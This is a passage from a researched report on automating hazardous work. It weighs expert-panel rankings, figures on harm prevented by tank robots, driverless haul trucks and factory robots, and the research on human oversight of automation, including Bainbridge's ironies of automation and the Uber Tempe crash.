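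If the panel votes on two aims first and then votes between the winner and the third, the aim left out of the first vote always wins, so whoever sets the agenda can choose the result. Average ranks don't help, because each aim has an average rank of 2, which a reader could easily mistake for agreement that all three matter equally. Such a cycle needs a particular pattern of disagreement, and a panel that mostly agrees won't have one. But to check for a cycle, a reader needs the individual rankings, which a table of averages doesn't contain.

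### Wording and scenario

The lowest-scoring scenario in the EASA survey shows how much the exact question matters. It describes a day in 2035 when a cyberattack has disabled the AI system for air traffic control, and respondents rated how comfortable they were with their own current skills for taking over by hand. Berlenga's summary presents the result as discomfort with AI replacing air traffic controllers, but an engineer who had never controlled traffic could truthfully give the lowest score without objecting to the system. The summary also gives 3.62 as the comfort score, whereas the detailed results give 3.52 for comfort and 3.62 for the average of all three ratings.

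The gap between teaming and replacement described earlier is therefore poor evidence about whether professionals would accept replacement. The worry about lost skills has better support, since the need for regular manual practice was the most common written reason for rejecting the scenario (30 items).

Answers also depend on whether experts choose from a list or use their own words. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analysed answers given by 4,260 AI researchers in mid-2024. Given a list of possible harms taken from a survey of the British public, respondents most often chose disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime. When asked to name their biggest worry in their own words, they mentioned malicious use (10.6%) and misuse (9.9%) more often than misinformation (8.8%) or privacy (4.0%).

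Problems of alignment and control also accounted for 4.0% of the open answers, and the "black box" nature of AI for 3.8%. The question asked for only one thing, so the answers record only first choices, and a worry that every researcher placed second would score zero. These percentages therefore don't show that AI researchers care little about either problem.

An aim can also rank low because people take it for granted. Few of the objections in the EASA survey were about threats to aviation safety, probably because the aviation professionals who responded assumed that an unsafe system would never be approved and wrote about unsettled questions instead. Removing people from danger could rank low for the same reason. An engineer comparing two tank robots may give it almost no weight, because nobody enters the tank in either case, but might put it first when choosing between a robot and a human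 inspector. A survey that asks which aim is most important doesn't show whether respondents chose the aim they would give up last or the one that most needs further work.

### Who sits on the panels

The people who do the hazardous work rarely take part in expert rankings. The EASA survey drew mostly on technical staff, and one respondent urged the agency to involve more controllers, pilots and maintenance technicians in system development, rather than mainly "back-office managers".

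Even research on dangerous workplaces has this problem. RAND Europe interviewed 29 safety practitioners in high-risk industries for Lloyd's Register Foundation's *What occupational safety and health practitioners need from an evidence centre* (2025). Most had roles in upper management, and the foundation accepts that it can't say what frontline or technical staff would need. This is a serious gap because the practitioners relied heavily on practical knowledge that people gain on the job and seldom write down. A worker who has recovered a jammed machine may know of a remaining exposure to danger that isn't in any manual.

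Medicine has a similar gap between those who decide and those who bear the risk. *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus*, a 2025 review, found that 27% of the panels included patients or other affected people. A panel's composition can also change the result. *Using and Reporting the Delphi Method for Selecting Healthcare Quality Indicators*, an earlier review, reports that ratings vary between medical specialties and between mixed and single-specialty panels.

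Some exposed workers might put removal from danger first, but others might fear for their jobs, or trust their own judgement in the tank more than a robot's. Regulators can ask them. EASA used worker surveys for a 2026 report on how working conditions affect aviation safety, according to ETF's *EASA report highlights fatigue and communication issues as key aviation safety concerns* (2026). ETF, a federation of transport unions, passed the survey on to its member unions. Questions about automation could presumably reach workers the same way.

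### A Delphi study that looks for disagreement

The Policy Delphi, which dates from 1970, is meant for questions without a single correct answer. Its organisers recruit people with different views and try to bring out disagreements and the assumptions behind them, instead of steering the panel towards consensus. In *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) used it to study European AI policy. They invited 203 experts in 2024, and 29 took part in at least one of two rounds. Most were academics, policymakers or staff of think tanks and other non-governmental organisations, and only three came from industry.

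In the first round, 21 experts ranked five aspects of AI governance from 1 (most important) to 5. The item on transparency, which also included fairness and trustworthiness, came first.

| Aspect of AI governance | Average rank | Spread of the middle half of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency, fairness and trustworthiness | 2.81 | 4 places |
| Access to computing power and use of data | 3.00 | 2 places |
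| Safety of advanced AI models | 3.00 | 0 places |
| Concentration of power | 3.05 | 2 places |
| Citizen participation | 3.14 | 3 places |

Random ranking would give each item an expected average of 3, and the actual averages are all close to that. Ojanen and colleagues describe the result as agreement on priorities with transparency foremost, which seems too strong. Transparency topped the list, but it was also the item the experts disagreed about most. Its spread of four places on a five-place scale means that roughly a quarter of them or more ranked it first and a similar share ranked it last. Safety had almost the same average, but at least half the experts ranked it exactly third.

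Some panelists found the ranking questions difficult and considered many options equally important, so the researchers dropped ranking questions from the second round. They also discarded a rating question because some experts had treated it as a ranking and used each number only once.

The study was more informative where experts rated a policy's desirability and probability separately. New forms of citizen participation, such as citizen panels, scored 4.14 out of 5 for desirability but 2.82 for probability. Experts praised participation in their comments but ranked it last among the five aspects. Ojanen and colleagues suspect that doubts about feasibility explain the low rank. One expert thought it even more important to define the mechanisms that participation would feed into, so the rank also partly reflects a view about what should come first.

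Rating desirability and likelihood of success separately would also help with human control of fast machines. A panel might find it very desirable that a person approves every action but very unlikely that this would work, and a single importance score would mix the two judgements.

The experts gave similar estimates of how serious the risks of AI are, but their comments also showed that some meant harm to society in the near and medium term while others meant long-term threats to human existence.

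The method has drawbacks, however. The experts didn't see the first-round results in full, and 7 of the 19 people in the second round were new, so the study can't show whether anyone would have changed their mind after reading the others' arguments. The shortage of industry members also matters for some results, such as the 80% of second-round experts who opposed continued reliance on self-regulation by industry, since only one respondent in that round came from industry.

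### When a ranking is useful

Organisations still have to decide where money and attention go, and without a ranking they may simply follow whoever argues most forcefully. EASA plans to use its survey in developing its guidance on AI, and Lloyd's Register Foundation commissioned its interviews to help steer a new evidence centre. These are reasonable uses. A panel that cuts forty possible projects to six saves a funder a lot of work, even if the order of the six is uncertain.

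A ranking of the three aims is most useful when the panel is asked about an actual choice, such as whether the next million euros should pay for a better operator display or for a second robot that can recover the first. Both options should already meet the minimum safety requirements, because a high weight on control does not justify sending someone into a tank full of gas. The panel has to include the people who would be exposed to the hazard, and the organisers should publish the full distribution of answers, with reasons, separately for each group.

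The order should also stay the same under small changes in method. If human control comes first whether the experts rate the aims or rank them, and still does when the panel excludes the people who build the systems, a funder can act on that with some confidence. If the order changes, the panel's opinions alone aren't enough to rank the aims, and the funder would do better to compare how much harm each option prevents.

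## How much harm does it prevent to take people out of dangerous work?

To compare options by the harm they prevent, we need to know how many hours people spend in danger under each one and how dangerous those hours are. A claim that a robot cuts the time in danger by some percentage covers only the number of hours. The remaining hours can be more dangerous on average, because machines tend to take over the routine part of a job and leave people the part that begins when something has gone wrong.

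### The tank in numbers

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose inspectors spend 500 hours a year inside a site's tanks, and each hour carries a 1 in 100,000 risk of death. The expected number of deaths is 500 × 1/100,000 = 0.005 a year, or an average of one every 200 years.

With the robot, nobody enters to inspect, but crews still spend 60 hours a year in danger on repair and recovery. Freeing a stuck machine is harder to plan than a routine inspection, so suppose each of these hours carries twice the risk of an hour of inspection. The expected number of deaths is 60 × 2/100,000 = 0.0012 a year, or about one death every 830 years.

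| | Manual inspection | Robot | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours in danger per year | 500 | 60 | −88% |
| Risk of death per hour | 1 in 100,000 | 2 in 100,000 | doubled |
| Expected deaths per year | 0.005 | 0.0012 | −76% |

The robot prevents most of the deaths, but it cuts deaths by a smaller percentage than it cuts hours. It would increase crew deaths only if each remaining hour were more than 8.3 times as dangerous as an hour of inspection (500/60). Poor reliability is a more realistic concern. If the robot needs 120 hours of repair and recovery instead of 60, the reduction in expected deaths drops from 76% to 52%. The calculation leaves out anyone harmed by a leak from a defect that the robot missed.

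The owner of this site could never check the result against experience, because the robot prevents about one death every 260 years. A thousand such sites would have, on average, 5 deaths a year without robots and 1.2 with them. If their owners pooled their records, the difference would show within a few years. Without pooled records, researchers usually count more frequent events, such as injuries, collisions or near misses, and hope that deaths follow the same pattern.

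### Driverless haul trucks

Haul trucks carry ore and waste rock around open-pit mines. Over 20 years they contributed to the deaths of 152 miners, most of them the drivers, according to NIOSH's *Haul Trucks Can Kill!* (2016). *Lessons learned from haul truck operator near-miss events* (Hoebbel, Bellanca and Hrica, 2025) attributes more than half of the deaths at US surface mines each year to powered haulage and mobile equipment, a category that includes these trucks. On 6 July 2026, a driver died when his haul truck collided with another, according to a *Fatality Alert* (2026) from MSHA, the US mine safety regulator.

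Driverless trucks follow routes assigned by a control system, with nobody in the cab. The data firm GlobalData was tracking 3,832 of them worldwide in July 2025, according to *WA leads way on autonomous vehicles*, an article by the Australian trade body HVIA.

Three comparisons from Western Australia suggest that these trucks have fewer accidents, but their estimates of the reduction vary widely. In *From truck driver awareness to obstacle detection* (2022), Pascoe, McGough and Jansz analysed 998 safety incidents at one mine. The Sustainable Minerals Institute's *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining* (2024) cites an analysis of records from Jimblebar, a BHP mine. The third comparison comes from a BHP executive's briefing to investors, which Australasian Mine Safety Journal reported.

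| Comparison | Result | Who supplied the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless and manned trucks at one mine, financial years 2014 to 2018 | 866 incidents per million hours driven, against 968 | Curtin University researchers (Pascoe and colleagues) |
| Jimblebar over the four years in which driverless trucks arrived | Overall incident rate down by more than 90% | An analysis of the mine's own records (Sustainable Minerals Institute) |
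| Jimblebar and BHP's mines without driverless trucks | 75% fewer collision incidents | BHP (Australasian Mine Safety Journal) |

None of these sources sells the trucks, but BHP buys them and had a reason to pick a favourable measure, because it was explaining to its investors why it wanted to speed up the automation of up to 1,000 machines.

Much of the disagreement is probably due to differences in what was compared. BHP's 75% comes from comparing different mines, which may also differ in layout and traffic. The 90% comes from comparing one mine with its own past, so it includes the effect of every other improvement over those four years, such as better roads or more experienced crews. Pascoe and colleagues removed much of that problem by comparing both kinds of truck at the same site over the same years, and found that the driverless trucks had only about a tenth fewer incidents per hour.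 Their result could still be skewed, because the two kinds of truck may have worked on different roads. The figures also end in 2018, and the software and crews have had eight years to improve since.

Counting incidents understates the benefit to drivers. At the mine that Pascoe and colleagues studied, the most frequent hazard for manned trucks was the driver's awareness, and for driverless trucks it was the condition of the road, including objects lying on it. Nobody is in the cab when a driverless truck hits a rock, so harm to drivers can fall almost to zero even if the number of incidents barely changes. The remaining risk is to everyone else in the pit, and Pascoe and colleagues conclude that driverless trucks transformed the mine's risks rather than eliminating them. None of the three comparisons reports the figure needed to measure the overall benefit, which is injuries per million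 hours worked by all of a mine's staff, including the crews who recover stopped trucks.

### Recovery crews and other people in the pit

One near miss shows why an hour of recovery work can be more dangerous than an hour of driving. In May 2021, WorkSafe Western Australia's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 286* described how two driverless trucks stopped at a mine after a communications trailer failed. The mine sent two operators to board the trucks and drive them away manually.

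The two trucks had stopped because other vehicles nearby had lost communications and the control system had projected a safety bubble around those vehicles. The trucks were still connected, but everyone assumed they had lost their connection and couldn't move. Following instructions, staff deactivated the other vehicles one after another. As the operators walked up to the trucks, staff deactivated the last vehicle, its bubble disappeared, and both trucks resumed their previous command. They sounded two blasts of the horn and drove forward. One operator got into the cab of one truck and took control, while the other jumped clear as the second truck went past.

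The trucks had indicator lights showing their mode, but the operators didn't look at them. The regulator suggests that earlier communication problems may have made the crew less alert to the danger. It also criticises the system because the trucks couldn't detect a person about to board and staff could override functions meant to be critical safety controls.

Stopping is the usual safe state for a truck, and it did protect the other traffic. But for the people who had to approach the trucks, a stop was safe only if the trucks couldn't start again without them. The same is true of the tank robot, so the crew has to cut power to a jammed crawler, not just wait for it to stop moving, before anyone reaches in to free it.

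A similar restart led to a collision at a coal mine in Queensland. An excavator operator was returning to the cab when communications came back after an outage, and a driverless truck already in position for loading reversed into the excavator. Nobody was hurt, according to Australia's Mining Monthly. The state inspectorate told mines to review how they restart after an outage. Many mines try to keep driverless and manned machines apart, but the trade journal reported that they couldn't do so at the excavator because no manufacturer had automated loading.

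People can also be in danger when the system is working as designed. WorkSafe Western Australia's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226* describes a night-shift collision between a driverless truck and a manned water cart. A controller had directed the truck to turn right at an intersection that existed in the control system but had no signs or markings on the ground. The water cart's driver was coming the other way and didn't know the truck was about to turn.

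Automation therefore benefits some people while others face the remaining danger. The truck drivers leave the pit, while water-cart drivers, excavator operators and recovery crews stay and share the roads with machines whose next move they can't judge from a driver's face. Incident reports like these show how people come to harm, but they don't include how many hours recovery crews work. Without those hours, nobody can tell whether the invented factor of two in the tank example would be too high or too low for a mine.

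### Factory robots and injuries

The best statistical evidence comes from factories. *Industrial Robots, Workers' Safety, and Health* (Gihleb, Giuntella and colleagues, 2022) linked injury records from American workplaces to the spread of industrial robots between 2005 and 2011. The records, which OSHA collected from about 80,000 employers a year, mostly cover high-hazard industries and exclude mining.

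The researchers didn't know which workplaces had robots, so they estimated exposure for each local labour market. For each industry, they multiplied the number of robots per thousand workers nationwide by the industry's share of local employment in 1990, then added up the results. An area that depended on car plants in 1990 scores high because car makers later installed many robots.

Injury rates might have fallen in areas with many robots for other reasons. To reduce this risk, Gihleb and colleagues predicted American robot use from robot use in the same industries in nine European countries, which local conditions in the US are very unlikely to have influenced. They also found no sign that injuries were already falling between 1996 and 2001 in the areas that later gained the most robots.

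The table gives the effect of one standard deviation more exposure, which is 1.34 robots per thousand workers.

| Injuries per 100 full-time workers a year | Average | Effect of more robots |
|---|---|---|
| All recorded injuries | 7.1 | −1.2 (−16%) |
| Injuries leading to days off, restricted duties or a transfer | 4.2 | −0.8 (−20%) |
| Injuries leading to days off | 2.2 | +0.1, not statistically significant |

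In manufacturing alone, the total injury rate fell by 1.75 per 100 workers, or 28%. Because the rate is per worker, the drop doesn't simply reflect factories employing fewer people.

The last row of the table shows that injuries that keep people off work, the most serious of the three groups, didn't fall. The paper's abstract mentions only the overall decline, which came from injuries after which people stayed at work, some on lighter duties. For the most serious injuries, the estimate's 95% margin of error rules out a reduction of more than about 6%. Gihleb and colleagues note that records of days off may be unreliable, so the result isn't final. But it fits with the fact that factory robots mostly take over repetitive and physically demanding tasks such as welding, packing and carrying. More robot exposure also reduced the share of people in very physically demanding occupations by about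 6%.

The same paper values the avoided injuries at about $1.7 billion a year. This figure is much less reliable than the injury estimates because it applies the average effect to all 153.5 million people who worked in the United States in 2011, although manufacturing was the only sector with a clear effect.

In Germany, Gihleb and colleagues followed individuals over time. An increase of one standard deviation in robot exposure was associated with a 5% lower risk of reporting a disability and a 4% lower chance of doing highly physical work.

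These percentages don't apply to a mine or a tank, because a welding robot spares people strains, burns and cuts, while a robot that works in a tank spares them a small chance of suffocating. The study does show that a machine can reduce injuries overall without reducing the serious ones, which is a good reason to ask for separate figures on total and serious injuries.

### Inspection, nuclear sites and bomb disposal

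Drones already do some dangerous inspections in Britain. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the country's workplace safety regulator, collected 247 examples of AI use from 14 of the sectors it regulates. *Understanding How Industry Uses AI in HSE-Regulated Sectors* (Chambers, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) reports that 6.1% of these examples, or about 15, were drone inspections. Companies mainly used the drones where access is costly or dangerous, such as on roofs, flare stacks and offshore decks.

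A larger share of the collection does not take anyone out of danger. A quarter of the uses were software that writes safety documents, such as risk assessments. Another 5.3% were training material, 10.1% were cameras that look for missing helmets or people in the wrong place, and 9.3% were driver monitoring. Together these are about half of the total, and they mostly support procedures and protective equipment, the two lowest levels of the hierarchy of controls. A different classification of the same uses puts 21% in a category for controlling plant and equipment. Some of those probably take people out of danger, but the category also includes ordinary analysis of process data.

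The HSE collection can't show how much harm any of this prevents. An anonymous survey, distributed mainly through LinkedIn in late 2024, supplied 150 of the uses, and HSE staff contributed the rest. The survey asked how AI had improved safety, but not for injury figures or hours of exposure. Chambers and colleagues stress that the sample isn't representative, and it includes very little from mining and quarrying. Respondents' plans for the next three years include removing workers from areas with dust, noise and vibration.

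The useful measure for drones and crawlers is the hours of climbing or tank entry they replace, minus the hours people spend in danger launching, retrieving and repairing them. If a drone finds a crack in a flare stack, someone may also have to climb up to repair it. The repair usually improves safety overall, but it means exposure falls by less than the full length of the inspection.

The effect of replacing workers is easier to measure in nuclear decommissioning than in most hazardous work, because the workers wear dosimeters that record their radiation dose. A site could compare the total dose from cutting up a set of pipes by hand with the total dose when a robot does it. The robot's total would have to include the doses to the people who install it in the contaminated room and to those who later decontaminate and repair it, since maintaining a robot that has spent months in such a room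 can itself be hazardous.

In bomb disposal, nearly all the danger to the technician comes from being close to the device, so the most useful figure is the average number of approaches on foot per device, before and after the team gets a robot. This figure can overstate the harm prevented. If the team uses the robot for simple devices and the technician still handles the difficult ones, approaches fall faster than deaths, as the hours did in the tank example.

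The source of any figure for these robots is worth checking, because several of the accounts of tank robots cited earlier come from the teams that built them. Those teams know their machines well but have a strong incentive to report the successful trials.

### What the evidence maps are missing

RAND Europe reviewed research on new technology and workplace safety for Lloyd's Register Foundation's *The intersection of occupational safety and health with emerging technology* (2025). It used AI tools to map 2,000 academic papers from 2021 to 2024 and reviewed six technologies more closely. It interviewed eight experts and held a workshop to check and refine the findings.

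| Technology | Amount of evidence | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Safety apps on smartphones | Moderate | Moderate to high |
| Virtual and augmented reality for safety training | Moderate | Moderate |
| Algorithmic management (software that assigns and evaluates work) | Moderate | Low |
| Collaborative robots, which share a workspace with people | Low | Low |
| Wearable devices that monitor workers | Low | Low |
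| Emotional AI (software that infers a worker's mood) | Low | Low |

The experts considered technologies most transformative if they eliminate or greatly reduce exposure to a hazard, or if they change how people work. Yet the best evidence covers apps and training, which don't remove the hazard. Part of the reason must be that these are easier to test. Researchers can randomly give an app to half of a company's drivers and compare the two groups after three months, but a mine can't easily run a random half of its trucks without drivers.

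The lack of randomised trials matters less for estimating the direct benefit, because an inspector who never enters a tank can't suffocate in it. Estimating the net benefit does require trials and good records, because it also depends on how often the robot breaks down, who goes in to fetch it, and what happens to them.

The evidence on how much harm this prevents has gaps, partly because, as one expert put it, "It's really hard to quantify what hasn't happened." Few of the studies that RAND Europe found had a sound comparison group. Research on collaborative robots mostly concerned technical design or priorities for future work, and very little of it examined whether people working beside the robots were hurt less. Some employers withhold their data for commercial reasons, and others never collect it because they bought the machine to save money. Published case studies tend to feature successes,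 and companies with a financial interest in a technology fund some of the research.

The six technologies that RAND Europe selected for closer study don't include inspection drones, nuclear robots or bomb-disposal robots. RAND Europe considered autonomous vehicles but didn't select them. The researchers also didn't consult employers or workers directly.

*Work Health and Safety Research Horizon Scan* (Rolf, Cuffe and colleagues, 2026) shows a similar pattern in Australia. Rolf and colleagues sorted 7,027 Australian publications on workplace safety and found 563 that dealt directly with new technology. None of the 7,027 was tagged for drones and fewer than ten for industry automation, while 279 were tagged for productivity and 160 for ergonomics. They caution that a missing tag doesn't prove that nobody has studied the subject, and some work on mine automation does exist, including the Western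 Australian studies described above. Still, Australia has one of the world's largest fleets of driverless haul trucks, so one would expect more than a handful of publications on how they affect injuries.

### Risks that leave the site

Some of the people who take on new risks work away from the hazardous site. Operators who move to a control room exchange physical danger for long hours of sitting, and an expert in RAND Europe's study made the same point about drones in manufacturing. Lloyd's Register Foundation cites, in the same report, a British survey of almost 5,000 employees in which more people said that technology had increased their exposure to health and safety risks over the previous three years than said it had reduced it. The survey covered workers of all kinds, so it provides little evidence about hazardous roles in particular.

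Automation may also harm people further away who label data. Software learns to recognise a pedestrian on a haul road or corrosion on a steel plate from images that someone has marked by hand, often a contractor in another country. Labelling pictures of steel probably does the same harm as any repetitive screen work under time pressure. Labelling pictures of accident victims or war casualties could be much more distressing. The mine's accident log doesn't cover these workers, so a before-and-after comparison at the mine will miss any harm to them.

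They are easy to miss in research as well. RAND Europe found little evidence from low- and middle-income countries, where companies often buy this kind of work. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Safe work* summarises a December 2025 panel where specialists said that the evidence hardly includes migrant workers and is weak on people in informal jobs. Some thought researchers favour whatever is easier to measure. The panel asked which hazards new technology displaces but didn't offer an estimate.

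Preventing one death outweighs a great deal of eye strain, so these distant risks are unlikely to reverse the case for a tank robot. They do affect who should pay for what, since a company that saves money by taking people out of dangerous work can afford decent conditions for the workers whose labelling made that possible.

### Jobs, danger pay and mental health

Workers who lose a dangerous job to a machine may not end up better off. In the United States, Gihleb and colleagues found that more robot exposure raised deaths from drug or alcohol abuse by 10.5% relative to the average and days of self-reported poor mental health by 14.9%, but had no significant effect on suicides. These figures cover everyone in the area, including people who had never worked with a robot, so we can't tell from them whether the displaced workers were the ones harmed.

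Gihleb and colleagues found no significant effect on mental health in Germany, although German industry used more robots than American industry. They think the difference is due to what happened to jobs. Earlier research they cite found that robots lowered employment and wages in the more exposed American areas. In Germany, growth in services made up for much of the loss in manufacturing, and exposed factory workers who retrained were less likely than others to become unemployed. This is plausible, but the comparison covers only two countries, which differ in many other ways, such as health insurance and opioid supply. The German result is also disputed, since Abeliansky and Beulmann had found in similar data that mental health declined as robot exposure rose.

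A displaced worker's next job may be dangerous too. In the American sample, service employers, almost all of them in health care, recorded 10.2 injuries per 100 workers a year, compared with 6.3 in manufacturing. A factory worker who retrains as a care assistant could therefore face a higher risk of injury than before, even though the factory's injury rate has fallen. The sample over-represents workplaces with many injuries, so the gap may be different in the economy as a whole.

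For mines, there is more information on new roles than on lost ones. According to HVIA, more than 2,000 employees of BHP's coal division in Queensland had trained in automation and data-driven work by late 2023. We can't tell from this how many truck drivers kept a job or what they earned afterwards. *From truck driver to systems engineer* (2023) is based on interviews with 25 workers at a mine in Western Australia about how their roles had changed and which tasks remained for them. Research on the industry had not yet explored this subject.

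Workers taken out of dangerous work may also lose danger pay. Employers often have to pay more for such work, either through an explicit supplement or through higher wages, because fewer people are willing to do it. When a machine removes the danger, it also removes the reason for the extra pay. Gihleb and colleagues didn't measure this effect, which will depend on how the employer calculates the supplement.

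Suppose the tank owner pays the crew a fixed supplement for each hour of exposure. When the robot arrives, the crew's hours and total supplement both fall by 88%. Expected deaths fall by only 76%, because each remaining hour is twice as dangerous, so the crew now gets half as much extra pay for the same amount of risk. To keep pay in line with risk, the owner would have to double the hourly supplement for repair and recovery. The inspectors who no longer enter the tank would lose the supplement entirely, and some of them might have preferred to keep taking the risk for the extra pay.

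## Can people keep control of a machine they no longer work beside?

When an inspector no longer enters the tank or a driver leaves the cab, the employer usually assigns someone to supervise the machine from a safe place. This works well if the person steers the machine directly or if the machine stops and waits when it has a problem, but badly if the machine runs for weeks without trouble and then needs help within seconds. Much of the evidence comes from cars, hospitals and laboratories, so it applies to mines and nuclear sites only by analogy.

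### What an overseer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be reducing risk. They argue that an overseer is effective only under four conditions:

- Causal power: the overseer can change what the system does or what follows from it. A broken stop button doesn't count, and neither does the right to object in an organisation that ignores objections.
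- Epistemic access: the overseer knows enough about the situation to recognise a risk and choose an action that reduces it. This knowledge doesn't have to be perfect.
- Self-control: the overseer can decide on an action and carry it out. Someone who badly needs sleep may lack self-control, and so may someone whose job is so dull that their mind wanders.
- Fitting intentions: the overseer wants to reduce the risk, and no other goal gets in the way.

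On this account, anyone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for the outcome, so an employer who withholds the power or the information can't fairly blame the overseer. People seem to feel this themselves. *Don't blame me* (2026), a drone-oversight experiment, found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less informed than those with one and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the drone's crash. This result concerns participants' sense of responsibility and doesn't show how well they supervised.

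The framework by Gaube and colleagues turns these conditions into questions a plant manager can answer. For monitoring, the questions are whether the relevant information reaches the overseers in time, and whether they notice it and interpret it correctly. For intervention, they are whether the overseers have the authority, skill and willingness to act, and whether the action is feasible at that moment. An operator may be allowed to use an emergency stop but hesitate because it would mean losing a day's production.

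The framework also divides oversight among several groups. In a mine, a controller would stop a truck that is about to hit something. Engineers would review months of near misses and change the braking software, and a compliance officer would check that the mine meets its legal obligations. The engineers and the officer don't have to react quickly, so their work is easier to do well, but they can't protect someone who is already in a truck's path.

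### At a remote console

A remote operator may have a narrow camera view, a delayed signal, and no smell, sound or vibration from the machine. The delay reduces the operator's ability to change what happens. If the picture takes half a second to arrive, the operator takes one second to react, and the command takes half a second to travel back, the machine starts to respond two seconds after the event. A tank crawler moving at 10 cm per second covers 20 cm in that time. A haul truck at 50 km/h covers about 28 metres before its brakes come on. The delay hardly matters for the crawler, but the truck has to drive slowly or brake automatically.

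Remote operators find it harder to know what is happening because their view is narrow and they can't use all the senses they would use on site. A driver in the cab can feel a soft road edge through the seat, hear a bearing fail and smell hot brakes. The owner can replace some of this with microphones, vibration sensors and gas detectors, but only for faults that somebody anticipated. But remote operators often have information that people on site lack, such as continuous thickness readings from a tank floor. Overall, they probably get better measurements but fewer hints of unexpected problems.

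Distance can help with self-control, since an operator at a desk isn't working in heat, dust or an air-fed suit and has less reason to panic. But it's hard to stay attentive at a desk when nothing happens for hours.

Whether overseers have fitting intentions depends more on their employer than on their distance from the machine. A controller who has to keep ore moving and also stop unsafe trucks has what Sterz and colleagues call a role conflict. They also point out that accountability can either help or harm oversight. Having to justify their decisions may make overseers more careful, but if each override requires a written report, some will let the machine's doubtful decisions stand.

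### Bainbridge's argument

Long before the current AI systems, a psychologist at University College London explained why supervising automation is harder than it looks. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, wrote mainly about process plants such as chemical works. Her argument goes roughly like this:

1. Designers automate the tasks they know how to specify. They leave the operator with the rest, and with watching the automatic system.
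2. The operator has to take over when something has gone wrong. That calls for more skill than normal running, because the situation is unusual.
3. People keep a skill by using it, and the automatic system now does the routine work on which operators used to practise.
4. The operator therefore gets the hardest interventions with the least preparation.

She contrasts an experienced operator, who moves a process to a new level with a few smooth actions, with an inexperienced one, who overshoots and has to correct repeatedly. An expert who has only watched for a long time may lose this skill and perform like the inexperienced operator. It is then hard for them to tell whether a strange reading comes from a fault or from their own clumsy correction.

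Supervisors also lack an up-to-date picture of the plant. Bainbridge reports that manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who answers an alarm after hours of other work may have to act before understanding what the plant is doing.

The problem may not show at first, because many early supervisors used to run the process by hand. Bainbridge reports a concern that automated plants relied on these people's skills and that later generations wouldn't have them. The aviation professionals who feared that air traffic controllers would lose their competence made much the same argument.

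The argument is weaker where stopping a machine safely is simple and causes little disruption. Bainbridge herself recommends automatic shutdown in such cases. A tank crawler, for example, can sit on the floor until someone has a plan. Her argument applies fully to an aircraft in flight, or to mine ventilation, which has to keep running while people are underground. For failures that develop within seconds, she rejects human takeover altogether and calls for a reliable automatic response.

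### Experiments on attention, takeover and trust

According to Bainbridge, even highly motivated people can't watch a display effectively for much longer than half an hour if hardly anything changes on it. She bases this on vigilance experiments by the psychologist Norman Mackworth. His participants watched a pointer that moved round a dial in equal steps, and had to report an occasional double step. They missed about 15% of the double steps in the first half hour and more than a quarter after that. This is a serious decline, but Bainbridge overstates it when she calls such monitoring "humanly impossible", because people still noticed nearly three quarters of the signals. However, Mackworth's signals came every few minutes. A fault that occurs twice a year must be harder to stay ready for, though no laboratory experiment can last long enough to test this.

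Taking over from a machine is slow for some people even when they are sitting at the controls. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, tested 26 drivers in a motorway simulator. The car drove itself, then prompted them to take back control in non-emergency conditions. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to do so. The median was about 4.5 seconds when they had been watching the road and about 6 seconds when they had been reading. Ten seconds would have been enough for most of these drivers, but not all. The experiment measured only how long people took to resume control, and understanding what is wrong with a plant can take much longer.

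Overreliance can affect even people who are paying full attention. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category for about 80% of the images when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Experience protected radiologists only in part, since the most experienced still dropped from 82% to 45%. Right suggestions also help radiologists, so these gaps overstate the harm done by wrong ones.

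*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, classes the evidence of such harm as a signal because it comes from single studies or from designs with known weaknesses. The evidence of benefit is stronger. In a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women, AI-supported reading of mammograms raised the number of cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the reading workload by 44%. An organisation can therefore benefit overall even if its staff sometimes follow bad advice. That argument is more persuasive for cancer screening than for a storage tank, where one missed defect can release all its contents.

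People can also trust a system too little. Bainbridge cites a study in which performance was worse with computer assistance, because the operators made all the decisions themselves anyway and checking the computer added to their work.

### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an operator behind the wheel to watch the road and take over if necessary.

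According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software repeatedly reclassified her and lost the history of her movement each time, so it didn't predict that she would cross the car's path. With 1.2 seconds left, it detected an imminent collision, but Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking to avoid braking for false alarms. The operator, who had been looking down at a phone streaming a television show, looked up about a second before the impact and began to steer too late to make a difference.

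This operator had a steering wheel, brakes and a direct view of the road. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had enough time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. In the terms of Sterz and colleagues, the operator had causal power and could have gained epistemic access by looking up. The operator failed to pay attention, which was their only task as long as the car drove correctly.

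The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It also criticised Uber for supervising its operators poorly and doing too little about complacency, a well-known effect of automation that usually works. Some months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. It had also disabled the manufacturer's emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving. The operator later pleaded guilty to endangerment, and prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company.

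Gaube and colleagues warn that overseers can become scapegoats for the failures of designers and organisations. The operator in this case did neglect her job, so she was not only a scapegoat. But a company should expect some operators to stop watching if it relies on one person to watch a competent machine night after night.

### Do people lose the skill?

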